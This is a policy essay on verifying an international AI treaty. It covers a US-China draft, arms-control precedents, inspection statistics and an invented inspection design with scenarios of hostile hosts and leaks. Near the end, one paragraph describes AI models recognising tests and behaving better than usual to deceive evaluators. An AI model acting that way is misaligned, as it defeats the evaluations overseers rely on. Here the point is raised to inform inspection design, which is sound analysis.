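Finding hidden chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a single analysis as evidence that inspectors could detect a secret site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. Running at half its peak speed, such a site would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three days. The analysis does not show that smaller sites would escape detection, but it would be unsafe to assume that a treaty could enforce a limit of 16 chips everywhere.

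An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would adopt the budget, which its members would fund. It would also appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the head early. Because the Council would act only by consensus, neither country could dismiss the head alone. In the road example, honest reporting was easiest to sustain when dismissal required joint consent.

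The same rule is much less attractive for inspections. The Council must approve each challenge inspection (a visit to check a suspected violation), so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. The draft partly compensates by protecting each country's own monitoring, such as by satellite. The other members would have no vote, although the Council could invite some to its discussions. Brazil objected to a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

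Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### The nuclear comparison

Accascina would rather have the United Nations build on its experience with the IAEA and points out that countries with no nuclear programme benefit from checks they could not carry out themselves. Accascina thinks AI companies might cooperate because they already use voluntary evaluations as evidence of responsible behaviour.

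In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts published proposals that also drew on nuclear arms control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports the ideas of Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. These measures are meant to stop an accident from turning into a war, and none of them would create an agency like the IAEA or send inspectors into a company. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

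A UN inspectorate would also need the United States and China to agree on the UN's role in overseeing AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that their policy statements differ on this. Each country has also been gathering its own partners. Associated Press reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, while the United States leads a group of allies concerned with AI supply chains.

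### Could anyone verify China's compliance?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thinks an agreement with China would be foolish because the United States could not check whether China was complying. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September. He contrasted the situation with the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Sacks is too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing and the location of the hardware among the things inspectors could potentially verify soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a workable scheme. Data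 centres would install simple hardware built only for verification, and two countries would share a data centre that both had checked, where computers could analyse the records without revealing secrets.

That hardware does not yet exist at scale. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Sacks also has a stronger case for smaller systems. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

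The level of certainty required from inspections is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to a War on the Rocks article on monitoring AI, neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

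The same article adds that a country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a large lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage. Trump says America leads by at least a year. American doubts about verification may therefore be hard to separate from a preference for no agreement.

### What 99 verification mechanisms show

In April 2026, two teams at an event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre used the centre's database of arms control agreements to study who inspects whom. The data cover 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish between inspections by the parties themselves, by a body the treaty created, and by an existing organisation. The last two are "institutional" inspectors. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count 33 treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*.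 Neither team explains the difference, but both use the same 99 mechanisms.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| All mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain why an international institution might carry out inspections instead of the countries themselves. Two countries can inspect each other, as the Americans and Soviets did when their inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories, but a hundred countries would struggle to organise this. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

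The type of treaty is associated with the choice of inspector, but the data do not establish causation. The bilateral agreements include several between Washington and Moscow, which might have refused outside inspectors in any treaty. One agreement can also contain several mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent decisions. For a treaty between only the United States and China, the precedents mostly favour mutual inspection.

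Institutions have a larger role when one country suspects another. Chennery and colleagues find that institutional bodies are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verification mechanisms in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. The database records what agreements provide for, not how often anyone used those provisions. The sample is also small, and if two of the nine mechanisms had been assigned to others, the institutional share would have been barely more than half.

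Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the history to design an inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It has three layers:

- A monitoring network would watch electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit sites after something unusual, at a member's request or, for the most important facilities, as a routine.
- Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

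Using the network for most of the work makes sense because site visits take a lot of labour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now but unable to provide continuous monitoring. The automatic trigger is the most original part of the design. It addresses the tendency of states not to demand challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. But a popular new product could also set it off by causing a sudden rise in computing, and a cheat who knew the threshold could stay just below it. Someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold, and governments would argue over who should do it.

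### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Andersson Sundén and colleagues list three limits to their comparison. Many chemical weapons inspectors look for substances such as sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a model's ability was dangerous, not just whether something was present.

Pay is the second limit. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. Two large governments could easily afford this, but they might not want to pay inspectors several times what their own senior officials earn. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it makes its inspectors leave after seven years.

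The third is speed. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Better training methods can also produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run at an unchanged threshold would achieve what had once taken eight times as much computing. A company could then obey the treaty and still build the kind of model the treaty was meant to cover.

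Inspections could also expose secrets that are easy to copy. A rival could try out a stolen training method the same week, whereas an inspector who memorised the layout of an enrichment plant could not build one from that knowledge alone. War on the Rocks explains that even a series of usage totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI tools for catching cheats would also be better at extracting such secrets. The article proposes "filterability", which means that the company must be able to separate the proof of compliance from its other information and check what the inspectors kept. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

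AI companies' links to national security make leaks more serious. The same chips may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, but AI inspectors would have to begin with the two most powerful countries in the field. Both governments would remember how American intelligence used UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq.

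Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express. If a model recognises the tests run by two honest teams, both can reach the same wrong answer. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem when they weigh uranium, because its weight doesn't depend on who is watching, so a second measurement is a good check on the first. AI inspectors would need to look at records of how the company trained the model and how the model behaved in ordinary use, as well as at test scores.

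### A worked design: one team and two authorities

In the following example, a treaty between the United States and China requires companies to declare large training runs in advance. This starting point comes from War on the Rocks. National law binds the companies, and the two governments jointly run a secretariat. The remaining details and all the numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical case, a treaty covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations. An American company declares a run of about 10²⁶ operations, using 50,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of full speed. The American regulator is the host authority, and the treaty's secretariat is the wider international body. One team of six inspectors works for both because there are too few qualified people for two teams.

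The secretariat keeps a list of candidates who are citizens of neither country. The regulator can strike off up to a quarter of them without giving a reason, and the team is drawn at random from the rest. Both governments pay into a fund a year in advance, and the fund pays each inspector a fixed salary regardless of what they find. Inspectors serve for five years and can be dismissed only if both authorities consent. Either authority can suspend one member of the team at a time for 30 days, on full pay, while the next person in the draw takes over.

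The authorities see different evidence:

| Evidence | American regulator | Treaty secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | All of it | All of it |
| Logs of the chips' work | All of them | The total, and the results of the team's checks |
| Training code and methods | On the company's premises | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Full results | The team's method, and whether the model crossed an agreed line |
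| Team's report | The full text | All conclusions, with redactions marked |

The team starts by taking stock, as inspectors do at a nuclear plant, comparing the computing work the company declared with the work recorded in the chips' logs. If the logs show that the chips ran for 75 days instead of the declared 60, they performed about 25% more operations than the company declared. The cause might be a hardware fault that forced the company to repeat some of the work, or a second, undeclared model. To find out, the team examines the code and interviews staff with no manager or official in the room.

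The team also compares tamper-resistant logs with the company's own records for 60 servers chosen at random from 6,250. If 5% of the servers did undeclared work, the team has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance falls to about 45%.

The timetable starts when the secretariat asks for an inspection, which requires no vote:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company must stop deleting records |
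| 2 | The team enters the site |
| 14 | The company and regulator receive a draft |
| 17 | Their deadline for proposing redactions |
| 21 | Both authorities receive the report at the same hour |
| 28 | Each authority states its own conclusion |
| 42 | If they disagree, a second team completes a back-check |

A referee from a third country, whom both governments accepted before the treaty began, rules on the redactions. The referee can remove evidence that would expose commercial or military secrets, but cannot change a conclusion. If there is no ruling by day 21, the disputed evidence stays out of the secretariat's copy and the team marks the point as unverified, so stalling cannot produce a clean report.

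The company cannot use the model while the authorities disagree. This ban ends on day 42 whatever the back-check finds, because otherwise China could delay an American product by refusing to be satisfied. If the authorities still disagree, both governments receive both conclusions, and China may postpone one inspection on its own territory. That penalty is weak, but a stronger one would give each government more reason to invent disagreements.

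### A hostile host, a divided treaty group and a leak

Suppose the American government wants to hide what the company is doing and locks the gate. On day 3 the secretariat tells both governments that it could not verify the declaration. No vote can delay this notice, so the United States cannot gain weeks by arguing. But the inspectors are still outside, and the treaty cannot force the gate open, just as the IAEA cannot force its way into Iran's bombed plants.

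A cleverer government would let the inspectors in but train a second model at a military base it had left off the chip inventory. The declared site's records could still balance perfectly, so only evidence from elsewhere, such as chip sales, electricity use or a whistleblower, could expose the base. The government's regulator also sees nearly everything, so the government could use that access to work out which employees had talked.

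A quarrel between the two governments would at first do less damage under the invented design than under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let either country immediately block the next challenge inspection. Under the invented design, inspections, reports and salaries could continue for the rest of the year because none of them needs a new decision. That design becomes vulnerable when the fund needs more money or the inspectors' contracts end. A rule that inspectors stay until their successors arrive would help, but unpaid inspectors would soon find jobs at AI companies.

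Requiring both governments to consent to a dismissal also works badly when they are in dispute. If an inspector had falsified a count in China's favour, China could block the dismissal by refusing consent. The United States could then keep the inspector from working only by renewing a suspension every 30 days.

Suppose a Chinese company obtains the American company's training method. The secretariat never had the code, so its files cannot have been the source. This is the main benefit of dividing the evidence. The inspectors, the regulator's staff and many of the company's employees did see the code. Records of who opened which file could narrow the search, but they would not help identify someone who remembered the method and described it to a friend.

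The dismissal rule has a flaw in the case of a leak, because China might refuse to remove an inspector who had helped a Chinese company. A sensible exception would let the referee dismiss an inspector on proof of a leak, without either government's consent. The United States might also invent a leak to get rid of the inspectors, so visits to other sites should continue during the investigation. If the leak were real, dismissing the inspector would not make the method secret again, and American companies would have good reason to resist the next inspection.
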